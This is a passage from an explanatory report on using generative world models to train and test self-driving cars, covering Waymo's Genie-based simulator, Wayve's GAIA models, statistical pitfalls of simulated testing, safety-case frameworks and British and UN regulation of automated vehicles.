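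Developers can also shorten the prediction. If each tenth of a second has a 1% chance of introducing a serious error, the chance of avoiding one is about 90% for a one-second prediction and about 67% for a four-second prediction. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so a planner that looks only one second ahead would not predict a collision until it was almost too late to stop.

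Keeping the policy close to recorded driving limits how far it can exploit errors, but also rules out some manoeuvres that an emergency might require. Qu and colleagues combine this constraint with a safety score between 0 and 1 that a vision-language model assigns to each recorded situation. The world model learns to predict the score, and a low score reduces the influence of reward on training. They report safer driving in simulation, including when traffic became denser. The method still depends on the vision-language model detecting danger.

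Better test data would at least expose the errors. *BranchDrive* (2026) provides several simulated futures for the same moment, each following a different action by the car. Developers can use it to check whether a world model correctly predicts how the outcomes of braking and continuing differ, which a recording of a single drive cannot show.

### Longer predictions and traffic that reacts

ReSim predicts beyond four seconds by using the last nine images it generated as the new history. Yang and colleagues show that its video is still sharp after 30 seconds, when Vista's has lost much of the scene. However, a sharp video can still be inaccurate, and errors compound here as they do in imitation learning.

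Han and colleagues try to reduce this build-up by comparing each new predicted state with several earlier ones. They also separate the car's own state from its surroundings and give more weight to road users who matter for its next decision. This weighting becomes more important in longer predictions, because people have time to react. Zhang and colleagues restricted their benchmark to about one second partly because drivers need roughly that long to respond. In four seconds, the driver behind may brake too, and a pedestrian may step back.

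Han and colleagues trained a policy inside their world model. The policy succeeded on 63% of the routes in Bench2Drive, about twice DriveDPO's success rate. The next-best world-model system they tested succeeded on 53%.

### What a perfect prediction would leave open

The policy in *Crisp-Drive* has conservative, moderate and aggressive settings. All three learn from the same predictions and differ in what the reward favours.

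Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, use separate models for prediction and preference. They first train a world model on recordings of a car-racing game, without rewards. A person then drives for a few minutes inside the world model, where mistakes do no damage, and compares pairs of short clips from those drives. The person can also give a reason, for example that one clip is unsafe because the car drives onto the grass. A reward model learns from these comparisons and reasons, and the planner uses both models to choose its actions.

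Kazantzidis and colleagues found that such reasons could make the car safer in the ways people had named, but sometimes made it less safe in other ways or worsened its performance. The game is far simpler than traffic, and the person comparing the clips is not at risk of being hit by the car.

In the example of the pedestrian and the van, braking was the best choice because the penalty for a collision with another car was 100 points. If the penalty were less than 60, swerving would be better, even if every probability in the table stayed the same. A better world model would make those probabilities more accurate, but people would still have to decide how much risk to the occupants of other cars is acceptable to protect a pedestrian.

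## The Waymo World Model: testing a driver in generated scenes

A world model can also test a finished policy by generating what the car's sensors would record in situations the fleet has rarely or never encountered. Waymo announced such a system, the Waymo World Model, on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Engineers can use it to test how the company's driving software responds to a wrong-way driver or a tornado without endangering anyone. A failure probably reveals something to fix, but how much a pass shows depends on how realistic the generated scene is.

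### From a prompt to camera and lidar data

The system builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that turns a text prompt into an environment a user can move through. Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. It learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo then trained it further to also output lidar data in the format of its own sensors. Video alone is not enough to test a car that combines several sensors, yet most generative world models work mainly with images, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Waymo's announcement doesn't mention radar data, although its cars also use radar.

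Engineers can control the scene by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing what they want in words. For example, they could start from a recorded drive past a school, make the car approach more slowly, add a child behind a parked SUV and turn morning into dusk. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo would have recorded on the same drive.

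An older method reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from recorded images and renders it from new positions. Waymo says this method breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the recording does not show what is there. A generative model can fill the gaps, but it has to invent the content. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) describes a system that combines the two methods, using the reconstructed geometry to stop the generated scene from drifting.

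It is not entirely clear how long Genie 3 can keep a scene consistent. The NeurIPS abstract gives the duration only as minutes. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that Genie 4, announced on 27 October 2026, can do so for up to two minutes, double the earlier limit, which implies about one minute for Genie 3. Waymo built a more efficient variant of its model for longer scenes, such as negotiating a narrow lane with oncoming traffic, but its post shows examples rather than measurements.

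### Driver, Simulator and Critic

The generated scenes are one part of a larger training system. In its 2025 account, Waymo describes a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that creates situations for it and a Critic that grades its driving. Waymo adapts all three from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. It first trains a large "teacher" version of each, then trains a smaller "student" to copy it, because the teachers are too big to run in a car or to simulate and grade hundreds of millions of miles.

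The Driver learns in two loops. The inner loop is reinforcement learning in the Simulator. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving by Waymo's cars on the road. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them, and tests the new version in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Waymo releases the new version only after a separate safety review.

This arrangement lets Waymo turn one bad moment on the road into many test scenes. But because all three networks come from the same foundation model, they may have the same blind spots. If the foundation model had never properly learned what a school bus's stop arm means, the Simulator might generate buses that drive off with the arm still out, the Driver might ignore the arm, and the Critic might fail to flag the error. Koopman raised this concern in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an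 AI-simulated world*: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

The outer loop begins with real driving, which is part of the answer. Genie 3's separate training may also make the generated scenes less dependent on Waymo's own data, though the February post doesn't explain how the Genie-based model and the foundation model fit together. Waymo writes that "no amount of simulation" can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they drive alone.

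### Wayve's GAIA models

Wayve has published world models since 2023. The first, GAIA-1, had nine billion parameters and was trained on about 4,700 hours of British driving, according to The Engineer's *Wayve announces first generative AI model for autonomous driving*. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that generates matching video of British, American and German streets for several cameras. Engineers specify the car's motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the road layout.

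Wayve launched GAIA-3, which appears to be the newest version of its GAIA model, on 2 December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. EVMagz reports that Wayve trained it on about ten times more data and designed it to test driving software across different vehicles. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) describes evaluation as the model's main purpose.

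Waymo argues that a model trained only on a company's own drives can't go far beyond what its fleet has encountered. Genie 3's broader training should help, but ordinary videos contain no lidar data. The model may have learned from them what an elephant looks like, but it has to infer what lidar data an elephant would produce.

### What a generated scene has to get right

A generated video used for testing has to affect the driving policy as the real scene would. A video can look real to people and still fail to do this. For example, a faint haze that no viewer would notice might hide a distant pedestrian from the network. According to *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents another simulator, a world model can replace part of on-road testing only if it closely matches the production car's sensor interface, geometry, timing and computing budget.

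Developers can check this with a paired test, in which they run the same software on a real scene and a generated copy and compare how it drives. Raquel Urtasun, who founded the self-driving company Waabi, told Axios that its simulator reached a "realism score" of 99.7% in the company's own paired tests. A high average can still hide large differences in a few dangerous scenes. A poor simulator would also score well if the policy barely used its cameras. Impromptu-VLA planned almost the same paths without its camera image, so even a blank picture could score as fairly realistic in a paired test of planned paths. Developers therefore have to use scenes in which the policy needs its sensors.

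Waymo promotes its model for situations that its fleet has never observed, so in those cases it has no recordings of its own to compare with the generated data. Dashcam footage helps with the images, but the model still has to infer the lidar data.

Errors in a generated scene can make a test too hard or too easy. If the lamps on a generated school bus are too faint, the policy may fail a test that it would pass on the road, and engineers can discover the mistake when they investigate the failure. If the lamps are too bright, the policy may pass a test that it would fail on the road, and engineers would have no reason to check the scene.

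Simulated road users also have to react plausibly. Waymo says its model can show whether the car could safely have driven "more confidently instead of yielding". The recording shows what the other driver did when the Waymo yielded, but not what that driver would have done if the Waymo had gone first. Suppose one real driver in ten would have kept going, but only one simulated driver in 100 does, and every such case ends in a collision. The test then understates the risk by a factor of ten, and training on such simulations would make the car too assertive. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a model that accepts any action as input may still mispredict the response to an action that drivers didn't take.

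### What one failure in 100 scenes means

Suppose that a policy fails in 1 of every 100 generated scenes with a wrong-way driver, and that a car meets a wrong-way driver once in a million miles. The expected failure rate on the road is:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

= (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 100,000,000

In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week, so this would be about one failure a year. The estimate changes if either number is wrong:

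| True encounter rate | True failure rate | Miles per failure | Failures in a fleet driving 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million miles | 1 in 100 | 100 million | About one a year |
| 1 in a million miles | 1 in 20 | 20 million | One every 10 weeks |
| 1 in 200,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 20 million | One every 10 weeks |
| 1 in 200,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 4 million | One every 2 weeks |
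| 1 in a million miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | About one in 10 years |

A fivefold error in one number changes the result fivefold, and fivefold errors in both can change it by a factor of 25.

The encounter rate has to be measured in real driving, because engineers choose how many wrong-way drivers appear in simulation. In 200 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met about 200 wrong-way drivers, enough for a good estimate. But they would have failed only about twice, which is too few to confirm the simulator's failure rate. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, even the encounter rate would be estimated from only about two cases.

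Running more generated scenes makes the estimated failure rate more precise, but it does not correct for differences between those scenes and real driving. At 95% confidence, one failure in 100 runs is compatible with failure rates from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A hundred failures in 10,000 runs narrow the range to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

That rate can be misleading even if every image is perfect. Suppose the policy fails in 0.5% of encounters by day and 5% at night, and one generated scene in nine takes place at night. The failure rate across the generated scenes is then 1%. But if half of all real wrong-way encounters happen at night, the true rate is 2.75%.

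The balance between different kinds of scene matters as well. Imagine a test suite with 10,000 wrong-way drivers and 10,000 cyclists who swerve around a pothole, which a car meets once in 1,000 miles. The current software fails in 1 in 100 of the wrong-way scenes and 1 in 100,000 of the cyclist scenes. A new release halves the first rate but doubles the second:

| Software | Expected failures in the test suite | Expected failures per 100 million miles |
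|---|---|---|
| Current release | 100.1 | 2.0 |
| New release | 50.2 | 2.5 |

Someone who only counted failed tests would conclude that the new release was about twice as safe, although it would fail 25% more often on the road. Similarly, Ma and colleagues say that developers who oversample rare events during training have to recalibrate the probabilities afterwards.

### How generated scenes go wrong

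Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, catalogued the faults of existing world models. They generated scenes with six models and sorted the faults, which they call pathologies, into five types. Three of the models specialise in driving and two are general video generators, and all five of these continued street scenes from nuScenes. The sixth generates videos of robot arms. The examples below come from their review, and the last column gives one way in which each type could spoil a driving test:

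| Fault | Example | Possible effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor visual quality | A truck has an odd shape | The policy misses a vehicle it would recognise on the road |
| Inconsistency over time | A blue car abruptly appears from behind a truck | The policy has to avoid a car that came from nowhere |
| Unrealistic traffic behaviour | A truck crosses while the signals contradict each other | Engineers can't tell whether the policy obeyed the lights |
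| Physical errors | A car suddenly changes direction, and traffic lights float in the air | The policy faces a movement no real car could make |
| Ignored instructions | A robot moves a lid instead of the requested object | The requested hazard never appears, so the policy passes |

Baraldi and colleagues then had two AI models score the videos from 1 to 4, where 4 is realistic. The five models that generated street scenes averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. Each generator's lowest or joint lowest score was for consistency over time (1.9 to 2.2), and its highest was for following instructions (3.1 or 3.2). The low consistency is worrying for testing, because a driver that should fail can pass if a pedestrian vanishes halfway through a scene.

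The scores are a rough guide. Baraldi and colleagues acknowledge that human annotation is more reliable. The video models also produced videos of very different lengths, which affects how far errors can build up. Another AI model scored how the videos looked, and no driving policy was run in them. None of the video models was Waymo's, and all are older than the Waymo World Model.

The review also covers models that control vehicles, which could play the other road users in a test. When the researchers let copies of one such model, MILE, drive several cars in the CARLA simulator, one car hit another, and one crossed into the oncoming lane. The researchers give examples of these driving models' failures but no failure rates.

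Real drivers sometimes break the rules, however. In Austin, five vehicles besides the Waymo passed the stopped school bus on 12 January. If every simulated driver waited, the simulator would leave out a situation the car has to handle, so the generated traffic should break rules about as often as real traffic does.

### Scenes that are possible to generate but not credible

Ma and colleagues argue that even an accurate and realistic world model may leave out the evidence that should change a decision. In their example, a car is turning left across traffic. The crossing will most likely be empty, but whether it is acceptable to accelerate can depend on a pedestrian who might emerge from behind an obstacle. A model trained mainly to reproduce likely futures may leave out that pedestrian.

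Waymo's controls address part of this, since an engineer can request the pedestrian. But Ma and colleagues add that "generability is not credibility". They want each imagined future to have some support, such as current observations, past experience or a limited change to a known situation. A model can easily generate a child who runs into the road at 60 km/h, but no child runs that fast, so a policy that hits this child has no fault worth fixing. Training the policy to avoid such children could make it brake for dangers that don't exist.

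A short test can also end before a maneuver's effects appear. If a car merges a little too assertively, it may avoid a collision but set off a chain of hard braking behind it. A test that stops once the car is in its lane would count this as a success. Longer scenes help, but Ma and colleagues argue that the system also has to keep track of why the earlier event mattered. Waymo's Critic would have to connect a crash several cars behind to the merge that caused it.

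Their paper is mainly about world models that help a system decide what to do, and it contains no experiments. It is a good account of what can go wrong, but weak evidence that the alternative it proposes would work better.

### The missing results

Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out, and none appears to have come out since. Waymo told Axios that internal benchmarks show the highest level of realism to date, but gave no figures. Even *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical paper on a competing simulator, cites Waymo's blog post for Waymo's model.

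Other developers publish more than Waymo about how well their world models perform. *HelloWorld* (2026) presents a world model that generates lidar data and video for seven cameras. It tests whether scenes follow instructions, whether the camera views agree and how repeated generation affects the output. One test in the public benchmark *WorldLens* (2026) cuts the vehicles and pedestrians out of generated videos and measures how confidently a classifier recognises them. Such scores would let outsiders compare Waymo's model with others, but they wouldn't show whether Waymo's policy brakes for a generated pedestrian exactly when it would brake for a real one.

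A more convincing check would test whether the simulator can reproduce known failures. Waymo knows which software release made its cars drive past stopped school buses, so it could run that release in generated bus scenes and see whether the violations recur at a similar rate. If the faulty release passed, a pass by newer software would be little evidence that it handles school buses safely.

One of the generated scenes in the February post is a suburban street under floodwater. In April, a Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, so the company could evidently generate this hazard before its cars could reliably avoid it. The accident doesn't prove that a test missed the fault, because the post doesn't show how the software drove in the generated street.

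Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models is "the ultimate in hubris" and will lead to deaths. Waymo replied by citing its safety record over 127 million driverless miles, including a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. That record is good evidence about the cars on the roads where they drove, but it provides little evidence about the simulator. Waymo had already driven nearly 200 million miles when it announced the model, so the record ends well before the announcement.

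### Finding faults and certifying safety

The best argument for generated tests is that the alternatives can't cover rare dangers. In its report on GAIA-2, Automotive World puts the US crash rate at one per 535,000 miles, with 0.064% of crashes involving a tree. That is one tree collision in about 840 million miles, which a fleet driving two million miles a week would take eight years to cover. Nobody can responsibly stage such crashes on public roads, and James notes that test tracks don't capture the complexity of real streets.

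A company could also repeat generated tests for every release. Running each of the 108 combinations of conditions at a stopped school bus 100 times would take 10,800 simulations. Waymo could run only a small fraction of that number in its parking-lot tests with real buses. If its test suite had included a bus about to pull out in traffic, with accurate reactions from the other vehicles, Waymo might have caught the August 2025 fault before the public did.

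To reveal a fault, a simulator only has to be accurate about the scene in which the fault appears. Engineers can watch the failure, judge whether the scene is credible and try to reproduce the failure on a track. They can start repairing the fault without knowing how often it would occur.

Certifying that a car is safe enough requires much more. The simulator has to produce the right failure rate for every kind of scene that contributes much to the risk, and the developer has to know how often each kind occurs. The test suite also has to include dangers that nobody thought to request, and Koopman told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. Axios expects that regulators may eventually use simulated driving tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Urtasun, whose company markets itself on the accuracy of its simulator, thinks developers should first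 have to prove that their simulators are accurate.

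## Safety cases for end-to-end driving: the Warwick and SimLingo proposals

Tests show how a driving policy behaved in particular scenes, but a regulator has to decide whether the car is safe enough for public roads. A safety case explains why the test results and other evidence justify concluding that it is. Two recent proposals adapt safety cases to learned driving. One is a general framework from the University of Warwick, and the other is a set of templates, built around a research model called SimLingo, for vision-language-action models (VLAs) that take instructions in ordinary language.

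### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at crossings". Evidence is a measurement, document or proof that bears on the claim, such as a record of 500 simulated crossings. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, such as that the 500 crossings cover the layouts, weather and light in which the car will operate. If all 500 were in daylight, the argument fails for night driving even though the car passed every test.

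Most claims are too broad to support directly, so developers break them into narrower claims until each one has its own evidence. The result is a tree with "the vehicle is acceptably safe" at the top. Many developers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows.

In a modular car, the safety case's tree of claims can follow the car's design. One branch contains the claim that the perception module detects pedestrians, and another contains the claim that the planning module brakes for every detected pedestrian. Engineers can check the two claims separately. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier safety cases for learned components, including one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians.

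Separate modules can also make a strong claim cheaper to support. Suppose a car has one detector that uses cameras and another that uses lidar, and it brakes if either finds a pedestrian. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a miss. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is:

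1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

For a network without separate detectors, engineers would need about 3 million tests of the whole system to support the same figure. But the claim that two detectors fail independently needs evidence, since heavy rain can blind both at once.

An end-to-end network does not plan its path from an explicit list of pedestrians. It can be made to produce such a list as an extra output, but the list may not reflect what determined the path, which is the same doubt that applies to Alpamayo's reasoning traces. Developers also cannot simply cite compliance with standards, because validated standards for end-to-end systems are lacking, as Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

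### The Warwick framework

Chen and colleagues build on Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed to make safety cases more rigorous. It sorts the steps of an argument into five types:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific, for example by replacing "yields" with a stopping distance.
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one.
- Decomposition splits a claim into simpler ones.
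- Calculation supports a claim with numbers.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a measurement or document.

A side claim states what has to be true for a step in the argument to be valid. A defeater is an explicit reason why a claim might be false. For a claim based on simulation, one defeater would be that the simulated pedestrians are easier to see than real ones. Developers have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement, which is very hard to reach for a car that meets new situations every day.

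Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify which claims a case should contain, so a developer could leave out an important one without noticing. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by decomposing the case in three tiers:

1. The top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, becomes the claim that it meets all its requirements. A side claim states that these requirements are complete and correct. The case then divides into three phases: setting requirements, testing, and the period after release.
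2. The phases divide into 15 stages drawn from international standards. There are five for requirements, six for testing and four after release, including incident handling and software updates.
3. Each stage divides again according to a checklist from factory quality control. Developers consider the people, tools, methods, materials (such as datasets and test results) and organisational environment, and then how they measure the quality of each.

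The total is:

15 stages × 5 factors × 2 = 150 branches

Defeaters would add to that. A diagram this large is hard to draw by hand, so the researchers provide spreadsheets for developers to record the claims and evidence. Software to turn the spreadsheets into diagrams is future work.

The safety case depends heavily on the side claim that the requirements are complete. This claim is especially doubtful in driving, where many expectations are unwritten. The framework calls for reviews and stakeholder approval, but these can easily miss a requirement that nobody thought of.

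The case study applies the framework to AV2.0, the end-to-end driving system from Wayve, where one of the paper's authors works. It fills in three parts of the spreadsheets. For the requirements phase, the evidence includes documents that define the operational design domain and the intended behaviour, and a quality score for the dataset, because the network learns from data. For the testing phase, the researchers list the CVs of the test manager, developers and other staff, and checks that each person is suitably qualified. For the period after release, they list methods for monitoring the fleet, analysing accidents and retesting the car when its software changes, all subject to audit.

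The case study therefore lists evidence for a developer to collect and contains no driving results. Most of the evidence concerns how the company works. A well-qualified test manager makes good testing more likely, but the manager's qualifications are not evidence that the car brakes for a child. The framework places component development inside the requirements phase, so training, which gives an end-to-end network its behaviour, has no phase of its own. The published spreadsheets have columns for claims, evidence and measurement but none for defeaters, although defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are qualitative and insufficient for arguments that rest on complex evidence.

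### The SimLingo patterns

SimLingo is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. Yu and colleagues, at York University in Canada and Japan's National Institute of Informatics, focus on the hazard that a passenger may tell the car to do something dangerous, which the Warwick framework does not single out. For example, if a passenger tells the car to reverse, it might do so without checking whether someone is behind it.

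They start from hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard procedure in the car industry. Engineers list a system's functions, imagine each one failing in different driving situations, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. For SimLingo, the researchers list five functions, including interpreting the camera image, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They also list nine situations:

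- being at an intersection
- changing lanes
- making a U-turn
- overtaking
- speeding up
- keeping a constant speed
- slowing down
- stopping
- reversing

The usual procedure considers only hazards. Yu and colleagues add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the passenger gives a safe instruction. They use both kinds of event to derive two patterns, which are reusable templates with blanks for the details of a particular car. The first supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the second supports the claim that it accepts safe ones.

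A safety case needs to claim both that the car refuses dangerous instructions and that it obeys safe ones, because a car could satisfy either claim alone by refusing every instruction or obeying every one. Suppose 1 instruction in 1,000 is dangerous, and the car refuses 99% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 instructions, it would obey one dangerous instruction and refuse about 2,000 safe ones. The safety case has to set a limit for each kind of error, and making the car refuse more readily means it obeys fewer dangerous instructions but refuses more safe ones.

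Yu and colleagues stress that an instruction's safety depends on context, and want instructions explicitly labelled as safe or dangerous. But a label can go out of date during a manoeuvre. "Overtake the cyclist" may be safe when the passenger says it and dangerous three seconds later, when an oncoming car appears. The claim should therefore also cover the car's ability to abandon an instruction it has already accepted.

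The top claim in the example safety case is that SimLingo is safe enough to use in a stated context. The car drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Real pedestrians react to the car and to one another, so the claim would not carry over to real streets.

The procedure relies on the documentation and outputs of the system under analysis for evidence. The paper reports no new driving tests. It mentions that VLAs do well on CARLA's public leaderboard, but good driving on preset routes is little evidence that a model will refuse a dangerous request. The paper leaves ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work.

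### A branch for pedestrians behind parked vehicles

The following illustrative branch addresses the claim that a car yields to pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles. It uses the parts of Assurance 2.0, but the numbers are invented, and neither paper works through this claim.

"Yields" is too vague to test, so the developer needs an acceptance criterion, a result that the evidence must reach for the claim to count as supported. For example, the criterion might be that the car hits the pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. That requires about 3,000 representative tests without a collision, or about 4,700 with one collision. The developer should set the criterion before testing, to avoid choosing a number that the car has already achieved.

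As in the Santa Monica collision, the outcome depends heavily on the car's speed before the pedestrian appears:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

With a response time of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 25 km/h stops in about 5 metres. At 40 km/h it needs about 11 metres. If the pedestrian appears 6 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. The claim therefore has to cover the car's approach as well as its reaction:

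| Part of the branch | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The car yields to pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles |
| First sub-claim | The car slows down enough before passing parked vehicles |
| Evidence | Speed records from 5,000 road drives past parked vehicles |
| Second sub-claim | The car brakes within 0.3 seconds of a pedestrian becoming visible |
| Evidence | 3,000 closed-loop simulations without a collision, and 100 track runs with mannequins to check the simulator |
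| Side claim | The tests represent the streets and pedestrians in the operational design domain |
| First defeater | The car slows down because the traffic does, and would not do so on an empty street |
| Second defeater | The mannequins moved at walking pace, but children run |

The first defeater is causal confusion. Drivers often slow beside parked vehicles because the car in front has slowed, so a policy that follows the traffic or its own recent speed could record suitable speeds on the road without reacting to the parked vehicles. To test for this, engineers can start the car at 40 km/h on a simulated street with no moving traffic, let it approach a row of parked vehicles, and then repeat the run with the vehicles removed. If the car slows only when the vehicles are there, on many different streets, the defeater is much weaker. If the car keeps its speed when the vehicles are there,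 the road records no longer support the sub-claim, and the policy needs more training.

Resolving the second defeater requires changing how the car drives as well as running more tests. Suppose a pedestrian appears 3 metres ahead of a car doing 25 km/h, with one metre between the parked vehicles and the car's path. An adult walking at 1.4 metres per second needs about 0.7 seconds to cover that metre, by which time the front of the car has gone past. A child running at 3 metres per second covers it in about 0.3 seconds, and the car hits the child at about 21 km/h. The car has barely begun to brake by then, so a better reaction would help very little.

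At 15 km/h, however, the car would stop in about 2.3 metres. The developer could answer the defeater by making the car slow to that speed wherever children are likely, then repeating the tests with small, running mannequins. The developer could also exclude streets next to schools at drop-off times from the operational design domain. A child who appears one metre ahead would still be in danger, and the developer would have to record this as an accepted risk.

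The criterion of 1 in 1,000 also needs a justification. It is demanding if careful human drivers hit the pedestrian in 1 of 500 comparable encounters, but far too lenient if they do so in 1 of 5,000.

### "Careful and competent" drivers in British law

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving car in Great Britain only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. In judging safety, the transport secretary must pay particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires this statement to aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer overall than they would be without these cars.

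The government's draft, published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act permits. The department argues that this is still higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered this level unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured.

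The statement was still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September, the date given in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The government expects to have the full regulatory framework in place by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises a letter to a parliamentary committee.

Two of the ten draft principles apply directly to the parked vehicles. Cars should predict and detect hazards and respond to them proactively (Principle 3), which would cover the approach speed as well as the braking. They should also interact safely with the people most at risk in a collision, including children (Principle 7). Under Principle 6, cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so a developer could not offset worse results with pedestrians by preventing more collisions between cars. Any human drivers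 used for comparison should be sober, attentive, law-abiding and representative of driving in Great Britain (Principle 10), so a comparison based only on American roads would probably not be enough.

The draft contains no numerical target. The Department for Transport's reasons are that British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the near future, that risk varies between types of road, and that the government must decide on authorisation before collision figures are available. American fleets have found that even very large mileages leave the frequency of rare events uncertain.

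The department proposes to judge behaviour instead, much as a driving examiner does. British agencies have already adapted the examiners' framework for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test for automated lane keeping, which would compare the system with a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

The department expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. This is a reasonable assumption about people, since a learner who slows for a parked van in a driving test will probably slow for a parked lorry the next day. A network may have learned a much narrower habit, so an examiner would need to test it on many more variations of each scene, and the safety case would have to explain why those variations were enough.

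### What the UN rules require of manufacturers

The UN forum that sets vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains parallel requirements for other countries. The Global Technical Regulation has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains for Canada.

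After the forum's vote, member countries have six months from the official treaty notification of 30 July to object to Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News (2026) had reported that it would take effect in about a month, but the notification is more reliable.

According to the Department for Transport, the regulation requires the car to be free from unreasonable risk and, as a general concept, at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers have four main duties:

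- They must run a safety management system, meaning organised processes for finding and controlling risks, which is subject to audit.
- They must test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the test methods are sound.
- They must present a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.
- They must monitor the cars in service and report on how they perform.

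The cars must also record safety-relevant data for the authorities. According to UN session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits neural networks, because no fixed list of tests could cover every street, and developers could train a network to pass a list they knew in advance. But approval then depends heavily on how well officials can judge a manufacturer's argument.

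The human standard is also open to interpretation. Draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any approach is better than another. A British proposal from May 2026, also titled *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, mentions both comparing the system with a reference driver, as in Waymo's NIEON, and assessing its behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore claim to meet the same standard using very different evidence.

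According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has already listed testing whether safety cases are suitable as one area that needs more work. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, describes the UN rules as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

Technical standards supply some of the missing detail. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and lists topics the case must address. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera fails to pick out a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI, including checks on the quality and coverage of training data, and monitoring of the network while it runs.

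### Bias, independence and retraining

Developers trying to show that a car is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Chen and colleagues name confirmation bias as a continuing weakness of Assurance 2.0, and note that engineers sometimes write safety cases to document decisions they have already made. The SimLingo procedure is open to the same criticism. The analyst looks for suitable evidence for each of the most detailed claims and attaches it. The published steps don't include instructions for handling evidence against a claim, although Yu and colleagues expect the claims to help reveal remaining safety gaps.

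Defeaters are the main remedy, because they require developers to look for reasons they might be wrong. They work less well if the same team chooses them, since it may choose ones it can already answer. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which large language models suggest defeaters. These suggestions might make the list longer, but someone still has to decide which defeaters matter and whether the answers are good enough.

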